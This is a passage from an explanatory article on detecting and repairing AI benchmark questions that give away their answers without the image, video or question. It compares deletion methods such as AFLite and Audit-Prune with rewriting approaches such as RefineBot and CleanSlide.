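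Ovcharov tested models on 400 items with the question hidden, placing the key in each of the four slots in turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tends to pick the last slot, and it scored 12.2% with the key at A and 65.0% with the key at D. But its average over the four slots was 35.7%, so it was also using information in the options. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which is within the margin of error of the 25% expected by chance. The check takes four times as many runs, and it doesn't show what the model responded to. The model might have picked the longest option, recognised a true statement, or inferred the hidden question.

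### Looking for cues that people can read

To find out which cues are responsible, a builder can train a simple classifier on features that anyone can count. Namjoo and colleagues used six, all taken from the text of a single answer:

- how many negation words it contains, such as "no" or "nothing"
- whether it opens with a negation
- how large a share of it is hedging, such as "might" or "usually"
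- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- how varied its vocabulary is

Their classifier gives each feature a weight and adds the results into a score that should be higher for right answers. They split the questions into five equal parts, trained the classifier on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. They kept both answers to a question in the same part so that they never trained the classifier on one answer and tested it on the other.

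The main reported measure of the classifier's success is *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". If you pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the AUC is the probability that the classifier gives the right one the higher score. An AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than chance with these features, and 1 means that it always scores the right answer higher.

Accuracy can mislead when one label is more common than the other. Without the features describing length and vocabulary, the classifier was still right 62% of the time on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. Its AUC was 0.50, so it had no useful information, and its accuracy came from one answer being more common.

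On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, where right and wrong answers are equally common, the classifier had an accuracy of 68.9% and an AUC of 0.715. It used so few features that the reason was visible. "Nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones, and "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592.

HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can recognise made-up answers, leaks far more. Its wrong answers average 11.2 words and its right ones 2.3. The classifier's AUC was 0.973, but only 0.544 without the length features. Of the 14,900 test examples in HaluBench, a later benchmark, 10,000 come from HaluEval QA and have the same leak. MedHallu, a medical benchmark of the same kind, had an AUC of 0.821. Word count alone gave 0.710, so balancing the answer lengths would not remove the whole leak.

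A language model does not necessarily rely on the cues that a simple classifier can use. To find out whether it does, Namjoo and colleagues trained nine more classifiers on TruthfulQA, using language models' internal representations of the answers instead of the six features. They then had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer, rather than the true one, had the negations, hedging and extra length. Five of the nine classifiers scored below 50% on these pairs, although all nine scored above 50% on pairs that the same model had written without regard to such cues. This suggests that the new classifiers had picked up the same cues as the simpler ones. Some of the errors may instead be due to the odd wording of the reversed answers, one of which begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice".

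This method's main weakness is that it finds only the features somebody thought to count. On SNLI, the six features gave an AUC of just 0.591, whereas the classifier of Gururangan and colleagues, which could use any word in the hypothesis, reached 67% accuracy against a baseline of 34%. The six features also leave out the question, so they can't show when the key repeats the question's words. The lists of negations and hedges are in English, so a benchmark in another language needs new ones.

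### Training a model on the test questions

Even a strong model with no bias toward particular answer positions can do badly on a blind test because it hasn't learned the benchmark's patterns. Asadi and colleagues showed the effect of learning them by training a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On test questions it hadn't seen, the model beat leading models that had the X-rays and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

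ReXVQA has a separate set of training questions, but most image benchmarks have only test questions. Brown and colleagues therefore train on the test set itself. Their method, the Test-set Stress-Test, uses a standard technique called *k-fold cross-validation*:

1. Split the test questions at random into k equal parts, called folds. Brown and colleagues use five.
2. Train a language model on the text and answers of four folds, without any images.
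3. Have it answer the questions in the fifth fold.
4. Start again with a fresh copy of the model and a different fold held out, until every fold has had its turn.

Each question then has a score from a model that did not train on it. For a multiple-choice item, this *bias score* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For a numerical answer, it is partial credit for getting close. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, for example, books are correct in 60 of the 64 questions that offer them, and a bookcase is correct in none of the 42 that offer it. A model can learn this from four folds and then choose books in the fifth. Builders can use high bias scores to choose which items to rewrite or delete.

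The average bias score includes both what the model learned from the test set and what it had learned earlier, so Brown and colleagues subtract the same model's score from before it was trained on the test set. The table gives their results for Qwen2-7B, a fairly small language model that was never given an image or video.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
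| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Only the two benchmarks with questions generated from templates showed large gains. An ordinary blind test could have missed the problem in VSI-Bench. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, about the same as its 24.2% on MMStar, whose builders had selected questions that require the image. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and only 5.4 on MMStar.

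MMMU has the reverse problem. Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from its questions, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice ones without the image, probably mostly from knowledge that the smaller model lacked. A builder who ran only the stress test would have thought MMMU nearly free of leaks, so it makes sense to run a blind test with a strong model too.

Gains of a few points depend on the scoring method. If Brown and colleagues had counted which option the model ranked first on MMMU, instead of the probability it gave to the correct answer, the change would have been +5.4 rather than −0.7. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and the researchers gave such answers the credit of a random guess. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain to 18.4, but some of that gain would have come from the model learning to answer with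 a letter.

Although honest developers don't train models on test answers, as the stress test does, they do train on similar questions, which can contain the same patterns. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions about different rooms from those in VSI-Bench. The training raised the model's VSI-Bench score almost as much without the videos as with them, and its advantage from watching them grew only from 10.8 to 12.4 points.

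The way questions are divided into folds can make a leak look larger than it is. If two questions about one room are in different folds, the model can learn something about the room from the first and use it on the second. Keeping all the questions about a room in the same fold reduced Qwen2-7B's gain on VSI-Bench only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

Brown and colleagues also tried a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on hand-designed features. It trains in seconds and shows which features matter. For questions about the size of an object, nearly all of its success came from the average size of that kind of object in the other folds. Dishwashers are all about the same size, so a benchmark builder can drop the questions about them or look for dishwashers of unusual size. Grouping by room lowered the random forest's score from 43.0% to 38.8%, a larger drop than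 Qwen2-7B's.

A hand-designed feature may accidentally include the answer to the question under test. The classifier's results would then indicate a leak that the benchmark doesn't have. To check for this, the tester can shuffle the answers in the held-out fold and compute the features again. If a feature's value changes, that feature depends on answers it shouldn't use.

### Why a clean result is only a lower bound

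After correction for lucky guesses and the model's preference for certain answer positions, a blind score shows how much one model extracted from the text. Another model may extract more, and the same is true of trained probes. When Brown and colleagues ranked VSI-Bench's questions for removal, the language model and the random forest picked largely different ones. A test therefore gives only a minimum for how much a benchmark leaks, and even a benchmark that passes may leak much more than the test detected.

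A test that withholds the evidence also cannot detect some shortcuts, as both Brown and colleagues and Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the right answer to every question about a set of cooking videos is the last thing the cook does. A model without the videos will score no better than chance, because it can't see what the cook does last. With the videos, it can get every question right by looking only at the final seconds.

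A builder can look for shortcuts like this before writing any questions. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 suggests imagining a model that has trained on many similar questions until it scores 90%, and asking what it still couldn't do. On the cooking videos, such a model might recognise the last action in a clip very well but still be unable to follow a recipe.

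## The case for deleting leaky questions

Dropping a question that fails a blind test is the simplest option. This wastes work, sometimes most of it, but nobody has to write anything new, so no new mistakes can get in.

### Why not fix the wording?

Namjoo and colleagues prefer deletion because a rewritten question needs its answer checked again. They had trouble with new wording when they used a language model to write false answers in the style of true ones for their pairs with reversed cues. In the first batch, answers meant to be false were repeatedly true. For example, a model that has to use a negation to start a false answer about whether ostriches bury their heads may write "There is no head-burying behavior", which is correct.

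The researchers changed the instructions to warn against this. The model wrote 240 pairs in the batches they used, and 131 made it into the final set, including 111 written under the new instructions. A second model flagged 40 of those 111 because the restyled false answer no longer made quite the same claim as the plain version. The researchers kept the 40 after checking every pair against written sources. One rejected rewrite had turned a general claim about juice cleanses into a claim about people with a sluggish liver. Reversing every cue at once is harder than shortening an overlong option, so ordinary edits probably go wrong less often.

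Deletion is also simple and reproducible. Brown and colleagues chose it for those reasons, and because rewriting could introduce new, unmeasured biases. Anyone with the original benchmark and a list of the deleted questions can reconstruct the new benchmark. Researchers who saved a model's answers to the original questions can compute its score on the remaining ones without rerunning the model, which they couldn't do after a rewrite.

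Choosing what to delete is hard because many cues belong to the whole benchmark rather than to one question. Suppose that of 100 counting questions, 50 have the answer "2", 30 have "3" and 20 have "4". Always answering "2" scores 50%. If the builder deletes all 50 of those questions, always answering "3" scores 60%, which makes the leak worse. If the builder deletes only 20 of them, the best score from always giving the same answer falls to 37.5%. Builders therefore use algorithms that delete a few questions, measure the leak again and repeat.

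### AFLite

An early algorithm of this kind is AFLite, which Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced for a common-sense test called WinoGrande and Le Bras and colleagues generalised in 2020. It trains many simple classifiers and deletes whatever they find easiest. Namjoo and colleagues adapted it to TruthfulQA's pairs of true and false answers:

1. Convert each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers with which a language model represents a text.
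2. Split the pairs at random into two halves. Train a classifier on one half to tell true answers from false ones, and have it label the answers in the other half. Do this 64 times, with a new split each time.
3. For each pair, calculate how often the classifiers that had not trained on it labelled its answers correctly.
4. Delete the ten pairs with the highest rates and go back to step 2. Stop when 300 pairs remain.

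Using many classifiers reduces the role of luck. One classifier may label a pair correctly by chance, but if dozens do, the pair probably follows a pattern in the rest of the benchmark.

The builder doesn't need to know the cues in advance, because an embedding reflects both the style of a text and its meaning. But AFLite can't separate style from meaning. It may delete one pair because the true answer starts with "no" and another because the classifiers detected something relevant in its content, and the builder can't easily see why each was deleted.

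### Iterative Bias Pruning

Brown and colleagues delete questions according to the bias score from their stress test, which is high for questions that a model can answer from the text alone. The builder chooses the maximum number of questions to delete, the number to delete per round, and a score low enough to accept. Their algorithm, Iterative Bias Pruning, then works as follows:

1. Compute the bias score of every remaining question.
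2. Stop if no score is above the acceptable level.
3. Otherwise, delete one batch of questions, chosen mainly by their scores.
4. Go back to step 1, unless the number of deletions has reached the maximum.

For questions with numerical answers, the builder can draw the batch at random, with high-scoring questions more likely to be picked, instead of always taking the highest-scoring questions. If one object is the correct answer too often, the builder can delete questions until the correct answers are spread more evenly across objects. Small batches keep the scores up to date but take more computation.

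The algorithm deleted 937 of 3,056 questions from VSI-Bench, and the remaining 2,119 form VSI-Bench-Debiased. The researchers used the random forest to compute the scores, then tested their video model on both versions of the benchmark, before and after training it on similar questions.

| | VSI-Bench, with video | VSI-Bench, without | Debiased, with video | Debiased, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
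| Before training | 36.7% | 25.9% | 31.3% | 20.3% |
| After training | 57.1% | 44.7% | 48.7% | 32.0% |
| Gain in points | 20.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 11.7 |

The gain without the videos was 92% as large as the gain with them on the original benchmark, but 67% as large on the smaller one. A rise in the score on the smaller benchmark is therefore better evidence that a model has learned to use the videos. Seeing the videos also helped the trained model more there, adding 16.6 points compared with 12.4 on the original.

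The improvement is only partial, since a gain of 11.7 points without any videos means that many patterns remain. Before training, seeing the videos gave almost the same advantage on both versions, 10.8 and 11.0 points, because deletion lowered the scores with and without videos by five to six points each. For a model that hasn't learned the benchmark's patterns, the smaller version is therefore harder but no better at distinguishing answers based on the videos from guesses.

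### Audit-Prune

Namjoo and colleagues designed their own algorithm, Audit-Prune, for benchmarks that pair one true answer with one false one. It targets the six surface features that their classifier uses, such as negation and length. It gives each pair a score for how strongly the pair reinforces the benchmark's overall pattern:

b = Σ |w| × |g| × m

The sum runs over the six features. For each feature:

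- g is the value for the true answer minus the value for the false one, divided by the feature's standard deviation across the benchmark.
- w is the weight that the classifier gives the feature.
- m is 1 if the difference points the same way as the average difference across the benchmark, and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, the question is what happens if you swallow chewing gum. The true answer is "Nothing, you just pass it" and the false one is "It sits in your stomach for seven years". The standard deviations and weights in the table are also invented.

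| Feature | True | False | Standard deviation | g | m | w | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +2.0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Opens with a negation | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | +2.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Number of words | 5 | 8 | 4 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The other three features add nothing, because neither answer hedges or repeats a word, and the words in both average four letters. The pair's score is 2.1. Length doesn't add to it because the pair's true answer is the shorter one, whereas true answers in TruthfulQA are slightly longer on average (9.4 words against 8.6).

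Negation would add nothing to the score of a pair whose *false* answer began with "no", so Audit-Prune would tend to keep it. Such pairs are useful because they weaken the link between negation and truth. The finished benchmark can still contain many negations, as long as they no longer predict the true answer.

The algorithm deletes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier, recalculates the standard deviations and average differences, and rescores the remaining pairs. It repeats this until the classifier's AUC falls to a target, which was 0.53 for the recommended version of TruthfulQA. Some early deletions may have become unnecessary by then, so the algorithm tries restoring each deleted pair in turn and leaves it in if the AUC stays within the target. It goes through the deleted pairs repeatedly until it can't restore any more.

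Audit-Prune deleted 403 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs and restored 89, leaving 476. On this set, TruthfulQA-476, the AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528 and the classifier's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%. Rescoring after each deletion was necessary to get the AUC this low. When the researchers scored the pairs once and deleted them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

When AFLite cut the benchmark to the same size, the remaining questions had an AUC of 0.603. That comparison favours Audit-Prune because the AUC is based on the same six features that Audit-Prune is designed to balance. AFLite may have removed other cues that this AUC doesn't measure.

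Audit-Prune also doesn't always find the largest set that meets the target. With a target of 0.57 it kept 497 pairs, but with the stricter target of 0.56 it kept 536. Since the larger set also meets the looser target, the first run deleted at least 39 more pairs than it had to.

A better test of the cleaning is whether a model trained on the smaller set still picks up the cues. Of the nine classifiers built on language models, five scored below 50% on the pairs with reversed cues after training on the full TruthfulQA, but only two did after training on TruthfulQA-476. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, and the one based on Phi-3.5-mini from 43.5% to 58.0%. The smaller size doesn't explain the improvement, because training on random sets of 476 pairs left seven of the nine below 50% on average. On pairs that the language model wrote without regard to the cues, none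 of the nine classifiers' scores changed significantly.

### Whether model rankings survive

People often use benchmarks to rank models, so a cleaned version that greatly changed the ranking would need a good explanation. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models on both versions of TruthfulQA. Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders was 0.915, where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated.

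Deleting pairs at random also changes the ranking a little, because a smaller benchmark gives noisier scores. For scores near 50%, the margin of error is about 3.5 points with 790 pairs and 4.5 with 476. Fifty random sets of 476 pairs had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full benchmark, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than TruthfulQA-476. So the cleaned set changed the ranking somewhat more than a typical random cut, but not unusually so.

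A correlation of 1 wouldn't be ideal if some models had gained more than others from the cues, because those models should fall in the ranking once the cues are gone. But the correlation can't show whether the models that fell had gained from the cues or whether the change was noise.

### Deletion in practice

Deletion works best when questions are plentiful, as they usually are for training data. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained its first open-weight model, starting with over a million maths and science questions. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for each right answer, so a model that can guess the answer may learn to guess instead of working the problem out.

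Reflection therefore deleted yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and questions whose wording suggested a short list of possible answers. It also deleted questions whose answer could take only a few values, such as the rank of a matrix, or was unusually common in the collection, such as 0, 1 or π. For web-search tasks, it deleted questions whose text revealed the answer and questions that a model could answer without searching.

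Reflection filtered out the guessable questions it had collected, though it used rewriting in other cases. It rewrote science questions to specify units, precision and constants, so that students wouldn't get different answers by using 9.8 or 9.81 for gravity. A model writing new university maths questions had to revise any that had a one- or two-line shortcut.

Leaks can be especially misleading in a test meant to show that a model lacks certain knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from training data and checked whether the resulting models lacked that knowledge. They used WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, the score to expect if length gave away 28% of the answers and the rest were guessed at random. They had trained their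 comparison model on the unfiltered data only until it scored about 50%, so a model with no knowledge of biology could have come within a few points of that score by choosing the longest answers.

They gave three other models the options without the questions, dropped the items that all three guessed correctly, and kept the remaining 868. If three models guess independently among four options, all three are right only 1.6% of the time, so this rule removes few clean questions.

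Some shortcuts may have survived. O'Brien and colleagues later trained models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting their test scores to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit patterns in the test, although they didn't establish this.

### How much is left

A strict filter may leave very few questions. Yi, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *ExAct* to test whether models can judge skilled activities such as playing basketball or repairing a bicycle. Each item has a short video and five comments on it, one from an expert and four written by GPT-4o. The researchers dropped an item if any GPT-4o comment was less than 80% or more than 120% as long as the expert's, or if the two differed in length by more than eight words. They then showed the five comments to a panel of language models without the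 video, and dropped the item if more than 20% of the models chose the expert's comment. Finally, human experts watched the videos and removed items with other faults, such as two correct options.

*SUREON*, a paper on surgical videos (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026), reports that its finished benchmark of 3,521 items is about 0.9% of the original pool, which implies nearly 400,000 candidates. Some of the discarded items did not leak, because the panel's threshold for removing an item was no higher than the chance level. If the panel had five models, two correct guesses would be enough to remove an item, and independent guessing would remove 26% of clean items.

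Such losses are tolerable when a model writes the distractors, since it can write more. They are harder to accept when people write the distractors, as they did for DataVista, where the blind screen removed three quarters of the candidates.

A smaller set can still be more useful. Perez and colleagues improved the distractors in their own surgical questions and then deleted those that models could answer without the video, which cut the training set from 176,600 questions to 76,000. Seeing the videos added 8.7 points to the score of a model trained on the original set and 29.1 points to the score of one trained on the smaller set. Part of that improvement comes from the new distractors rather than the deletions.

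### Which questions go

Deletion also changes what a benchmark covers, because some subjects leak more than others. When Namjoo and colleagues pruned TruthfulQA, losses varied widely across its 37 categories, though they describe the pruning as broad because every category kept at least one pair.

| Category | Pairs before | Pairs after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 10 | 1 | 10% |
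| Nutrition | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| Superstitions | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| Law | 64 | 35 | 55% |
| Misconceptions | 100 | 78 | 78% |
| Advertising | 13 | 12 | 92% |

Superstitions probably lost so many pairs because the honest answer to a question about breaking a mirror is that nothing will happen. Superstitions, myths and fairytales together made up 5.4% of the original benchmark but only 2.5% of the new one. A builder could reduce this problem by setting a minimum for each category, but this would leave more of the leak in place.

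In VSI-Bench, the share of questions deleted ranged from 26.2% for questions about the order in which objects appear to 36.8% for counting questions. Within question types, Brown and colleagues deleted questions about objects that vary little in size, such as dishwashers and beds. Dishwashers in the videos average 90 centimetres along their longest side, with a standard deviation of 3, while ceiling lights average 72 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 56. The remaining questions are harder to guess, but they cover fewer of the ordinary objects that a household robot would have to measure.

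A benchmark builder who is still collecting questions can replace the ones the filter removed, for instance by writing more politics questions with varied wording. Deleting questions from a finished benchmark without replacing them can leave only one about politics, which is too few to measure how truthful a model is on that topic.

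## The case for rewriting questions and correct answers

The pruning algorithm deleted TruthfulQA's politics questions because of how people had worded the answers. A benchmark builder can keep such questions by changing the wording.

### What deletion throws away

Wording is often the part of a benchmark question that takes the least work. For *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025), 12 biologists wrote about 1,000 questions on microscope images. Choosing the images, describing the experiment and writing a detailed answer took them 30 to 40 minutes per question. Checking the finished multiple-choice version took about five minutes. Deleting a question that gives away its answer therefore wastes at least half an hour of an expert's time, while rewording it with a language model takes a few minutes of checking. Perez and colleagues describe expert annotation as the long-standing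 bottleneck in surgical AI, where only surgeons can say whether an answer is right.

Namjoo and colleagues chose deletion because someone has to verify any new wording. That is true, but if the evidence and the expert's answer already exist, checking a new sentence against them takes much less time than starting again.

Only a few words may also be giving the answer away. Suppose a question asks what happens if you break a mirror, the true answer is "Nothing happens", and the false one is "You have seven years of bad luck". In TruthfulQA, answers with negations are more often true, so a pruning algorithm would tend to delete the pair. An editor could instead change the true answer to "Your luck stays the same", which would keep a question about superstition in the benchmark and make negation a slightly weaker cue.

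False alarms also do less harm when builders rewrite flagged questions instead of deleting them. If Ovcharov's blind screen rejected questions after four hits in eight tries instead of five, it would catch 64% of the items in which the model can rule out two options, up from 36%. But it would also flag about four times as many clean questions. Rewriting those clean questions mostly takes editing time, whereas deletion would remove them all from the benchmark, so a builder who rewrites can use the more sensitive test.

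Exam boards commonly try out new questions on test-takers, revise the faulty ones and try them again. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, making the correct answer the longest option raised scores by four points, so evening out the lengths should lower them by about as much. This evidence is indirect because the researchers wrote both versions for the experiment rather than repairing questions from a real exam. AI benchmark questions can give away far more than this, and rewriting them can change scores much more.

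### The repair loop

A careful repair has five steps:

1. Find the cue, for example by having a model answer without the evidence and explain its choice.
2. Edit only the part of the item that contains the cue.
3. Check the key against the evidence again.
4. Repeat the blind test on the new wording, with the options in several orders.
5. If the item still fails, go back to step 1. After a set number of attempts, drop it.

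Editing only one part limits what can go wrong, but step 3 is still necessary. In the pancake example, an editor could remove the mention of burning by asking what the cook does before pouring the second pancake. If the cook turns down the heat and also opens the window to let the smoke out, the new question has two right answers instead of one, even though the options haven't changed. Only someone who watches the video again will notice the problem.

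In step 4, the model may still choose the heat, because a cook is more likely to adjust the stove than to put on an apron halfway through. In that case the stem is no longer the problem, and the item needs new distractors.

In *OVO-S-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) revised leaky questions first and dropped only those they couldn't fix. Their benchmark has 1,680 questions about space in videos, such as which rooms connect directly to a hallway. Many of the videos are filmed from a moving person's point of view. Twelve annotators spent about 804 hours on the benchmark, nearly half an hour per question. A text-only model flagged questions it could answer without the video. Reviewers then looked for the cause, such as a correct answer that was wordier than the other options, a wrong option that common sense ruled out, or a word the question shared with only one option.

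After the revisions, a second annotator answered each question without seeing the first annotator's notes, and two senior researchers settled any disagreements. When the same kind of leak kept appearing, the team added a warning to the writing guidelines so annotators would avoid it in the next round.

GPT-5.4 scored 37.1% on the finished benchmark from the text alone, compared with 31.3% for random guessing. After correction for lucky guesses, this suggests that about 8% of the questions still give away their answers. But on route-planning questions, GPT-5.4 scored 53.0% without the video, against a chance level of 25%, which suggests that over a third of those give away their answers. The second estimate is rough because there are few route-planning questions.

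One of these questions is whether the shorter way to the kitchen is through the living room or the hallway. A model can make a good guess from how homes are usually laid out, however neutral the wording. Li and colleagues themselves warn that typical rooms and routes create shortcuts to the answer. Removing this one would require videos of less typical homes.

### Rewriting pathology questions by the thousand

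People can't edit every question in a very large benchmark. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents CleanSlide, which has 148,654 four-option questions about 9,985 slides, which are scans of tissue from cancer patients. Some questions came from three older benchmarks, and a language model wrote most of the others from pathology reports. Another program checked the questions for leaks, and the language model Qwen3-32B rewrote the ones that program flagged. No model processed any of the slides during this work.

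To find leaks in the stems, the program searched for terms from molecular tests, words for a cancer's stage or grade, phrases that introduce a finding (such as "consistent with"), and statements of the diagnosis. It also flagged any stem that shared two or more content words with the key. Qwen3-32B rewrote 12,534 flagged stems, with instructions not to change the options or the answer.

One of these stems asked for the grade of a lung tumour "showing moderate differentiation and signs of keratinization". The options were G1, G2, G3 and G4, and the correct answer was G2. Pathologists grade a tumour by how much its cells differ from normal tissue, and G2 means moderately differentiated, so the stem gave away the answer. The new stem asks only for the grade of the lung tumour in the slide, so the question now tests interpretation of the tissue rather than vocabulary.

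If the model may edit only the stem, it can't change the marked answer, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but its edit can still make that answer wrong. The old stem described the tumour as moderately differentiated, so G2 was right whatever the slide showed. Without that description, G2 is right only if the slide supports it. The slide may not, because an answer taken from a pathology report describes the whole specimen, while a slide shows only one section, which may look better or worse than the rest. Someone who can read the slide therefore has to check the answer again.

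The program also flagged questions in which the correct answer was the single longest option. Qwen3-32B was given the options, with the correct one marked, and told to shorten them all to a similar length without changing their meaning. It rewrote 25,496 questions this way. The table shows an example.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor | Highly organized with uniform alveolar spaces | Uniform alveolar structure |
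| Distractor | Normal lung tissue without any notable aberrations | No visible abnormalities |
| Key | Disorganized tissue architecture with prominent mucin pools and irregular acinar formations | Mucin pools and irregular acini |
| Distractor | Dense and fibrous with minimal alveolar space | Fibrous with few alveoli |

The key went from 11 words to five, and the distractors from six or seven words to three or four. The key is still the longest option, now by one word instead of four, so it would still fail the same check. The key also no longer mentions that the tissue is disorganised.

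After the rewriting, 25.0% of CleanSlide's questions still had an option cue, compared with 49% for WSI-Bench and 35% for SlideBench, two of the older benchmarks. If the figure counts questions whose correct answer is the single longest option, 25% is about what chance would produce with four options, so a model that always picked the longest option would gain little or nothing. A rate of zero would be worse, because a model could then rule out the longest option every time.

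For leaks in the stem, by contrast, the ideal rate is zero. The program still flagged 8.5% of CleanSlide's stems, or about 12,600 questions, compared with 28% in WSI-Bench. Some of these flags are probably false alarms, since a list of suspicious words can't distinguish a giveaway from a harmless mention.

Pathologists then reviewed a sample of questions from the older benchmarks. They judged whether the text alone was enough to answer each question before they opened the slide. The marked answer stayed hidden until they chose to see it. The table gives the estimated share of these questions that meet each criterion.

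| Criterion | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stem does not give away the answer | 100% | not reported |
| Stem gives no partial hint either | 98.1% | 96.1% to 99.8% |
| Distractors are all plausible but wrong | 96.2% | 92.7% to 98.8% |
| Question is clear and clinically meaningful | 91.7% | 84.4% to 97.2% |
| Marked answer is medically correct | 85.6% | 76.9% to 93.8% |
| Slide is needed to answer | 82.3% | 63.3% to 95.5% |
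| Question is worth keeping | 79.5% | 60.2% to 92.8% |

Most of the problems were with the substance of the questions rather than their wording. The pathologists could not confirm about one in seven of the marked answers, either because the answer was wrong or because they couldn't tell. The weakest questions were mainly about cancer stages, molecular subtypes and treatment, which often depend on information that isn't visible in the tissue. Rewording can't supply that information, so a benchmark builder would have to drop those questions or ask something else.

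The review covered only questions from the older benchmarks, so it didn't assess the quality of the newly written ones. The pathologists saw only the finished wording, so we can't tell from their scores which faults the rewriting caused and which were already there.

It is also unclear how much the rewriting reduced blind answering. Qwen3-32B answers 41% of CleanSlide's questions without the slides, compared with 52% for SlideBench and 67% for WSI-Bench. But those benchmarks contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues did not try to lower the 41% further, because they consider it legitimate for a model to use medical background knowledge.

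A model trained on CleanSlide's training questions could exploit far more patterns. The researchers tested it on the 13,717 questions that a vote of three general-purpose models had got wrong without the slides. It scored 62.7% with the slides and 56.1% with a blank image. Some of the blank-image score must reflect real medical knowledge, such as which findings are common in which cancers, and some may reflect patterns in how another model wrote the questions. Either way, editing questions one at a time had left many patterns in the set as a whole.

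### Having a model explain how it guessed

CleanSlide's program could find only cues the researchers had thought of. For MicroVQA, Burgess and colleagues had a model guess the answer without the image and then explain how it had guessed.

They needed this because the questions in their benchmark often gave away the answers at first. The biologists had written long questions with long answers, and the researchers used GPT-4o with a simple prompt to turn them into multiple-choice questions. The correct answers came out about twice as long as the distractors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 88.4% of the questions correctly without the images. GPT-4o rarely answered well when given a sample of the biologists' original questions without options, so the conversion had made hard questions easy.

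To repair the questions, a doctor trained in writing medical board exams first converted 50 of them by hand, following the standards of the National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops licensing exams for US doctors. The researchers then tuned a prompt until a model's conversions resembled the doctor's, and used it to convert the rest. The correct answers were now only about 15% longer than the wrong ones, which removed the most obvious cue. With the images, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored five to nine points lower than on the simple conversion, but all three still scored about 80%, so most of the problem remained.

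The second stage was a program called RefineBot, which works on one question at a time:

1. A language model tries to answer without the image, reasoning step by step. If it fails, the question passes.
2. If it succeeds, the program has it list the strategies it used, such as ruling out an option that doesn't fit the stem.
3. A second model rewrites the stem and the distractors so that those strategies no longer work.
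4. A third model checks that the question and its answer still mean the same. If they don't, the run ends in failure.
5. The program returns to step 1 with the new version, for up to five rounds.

In each round, the rewriting model starts again from the exam-style version instead of editing its latest attempt, which keeps small changes in meaning from accumulating. It also receives the strategies from all earlier rounds, so it doesn't fix one leak by bringing back another.

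One question asked what had probably caused strange, eyeball-shaped features in an electron microscope image of a mouse neuron. The options were clumps of a human protein, ice from the liquid nitrogen used to prepare the sample, small sacs forming inside the cell, and too much heavy-metal stain. Without the image, the model correctly chose ice. It reasoned that sacs are normal in cells, but the question called the features anomalous. It also reasoned that protein clumps tend to be irregular, while ice can form circles.

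The rewritten stem describes the features as "spherical" and "atypical". The correct answer is still ice, but the new distractors include air bubbles and changes during cell division. The new adjectives give nearly the same hints as the old ones, so most of the improvement probably comes from distractors such as air bubbles, which are also round. Cell division is a weak distractor because neurons don't normally divide. Reading a model's explanation shows where a question gives away its answer, but a rewrite based on that explanation can still leave some of the hints in place.

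RefineBot accepted a new version only if both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered it wrongly in repeated tests. If a RefineBot run failed, the researchers started another with a different random seed. When no run produced an acceptable version, they kept the exam-style question. This preserved the biologists' work but left some questions in the benchmark that the models could still answer blind.

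Finally, each biologist reviewed the finished versions of their own 80 to 120 questions and made the smallest changes that would correct any faults. A new distractor was very rarely a better answer than the intended one. The person who wrote a question can judge well whether a rewrite still fits the image, but they also know the intended answer and may overlook an ambiguity that would confuse others. This is a reason to prefer a fresh reviewer, as OVO-S-Bench used. When the biologists answered one another's questions, with three minutes per question and internet access, they scored 50.3%. The researchers attribute this low score to biologists' specialisation, though unclear wording may have contributed.

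The table compares the simple conversion with the finished benchmark for the two models that the researchers tested in all four conditions.

| Model | Simple conversion, with images | Simple conversion, without | Finished version, with images | Finished version, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.4% | 88.4% | 51.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.5% | 82.4% | 51.1% | 47.2% |

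After correction for lucky guesses, the blind scores suggest that 79% to 86% of the questions gave away their answers in the simple conversion, compared with 31% to 32% in the finished version. RefineBot accounts for most of the fall in the scores with images, since the two models still scored 82.2% and 79.1% on the exam-style version it started from.

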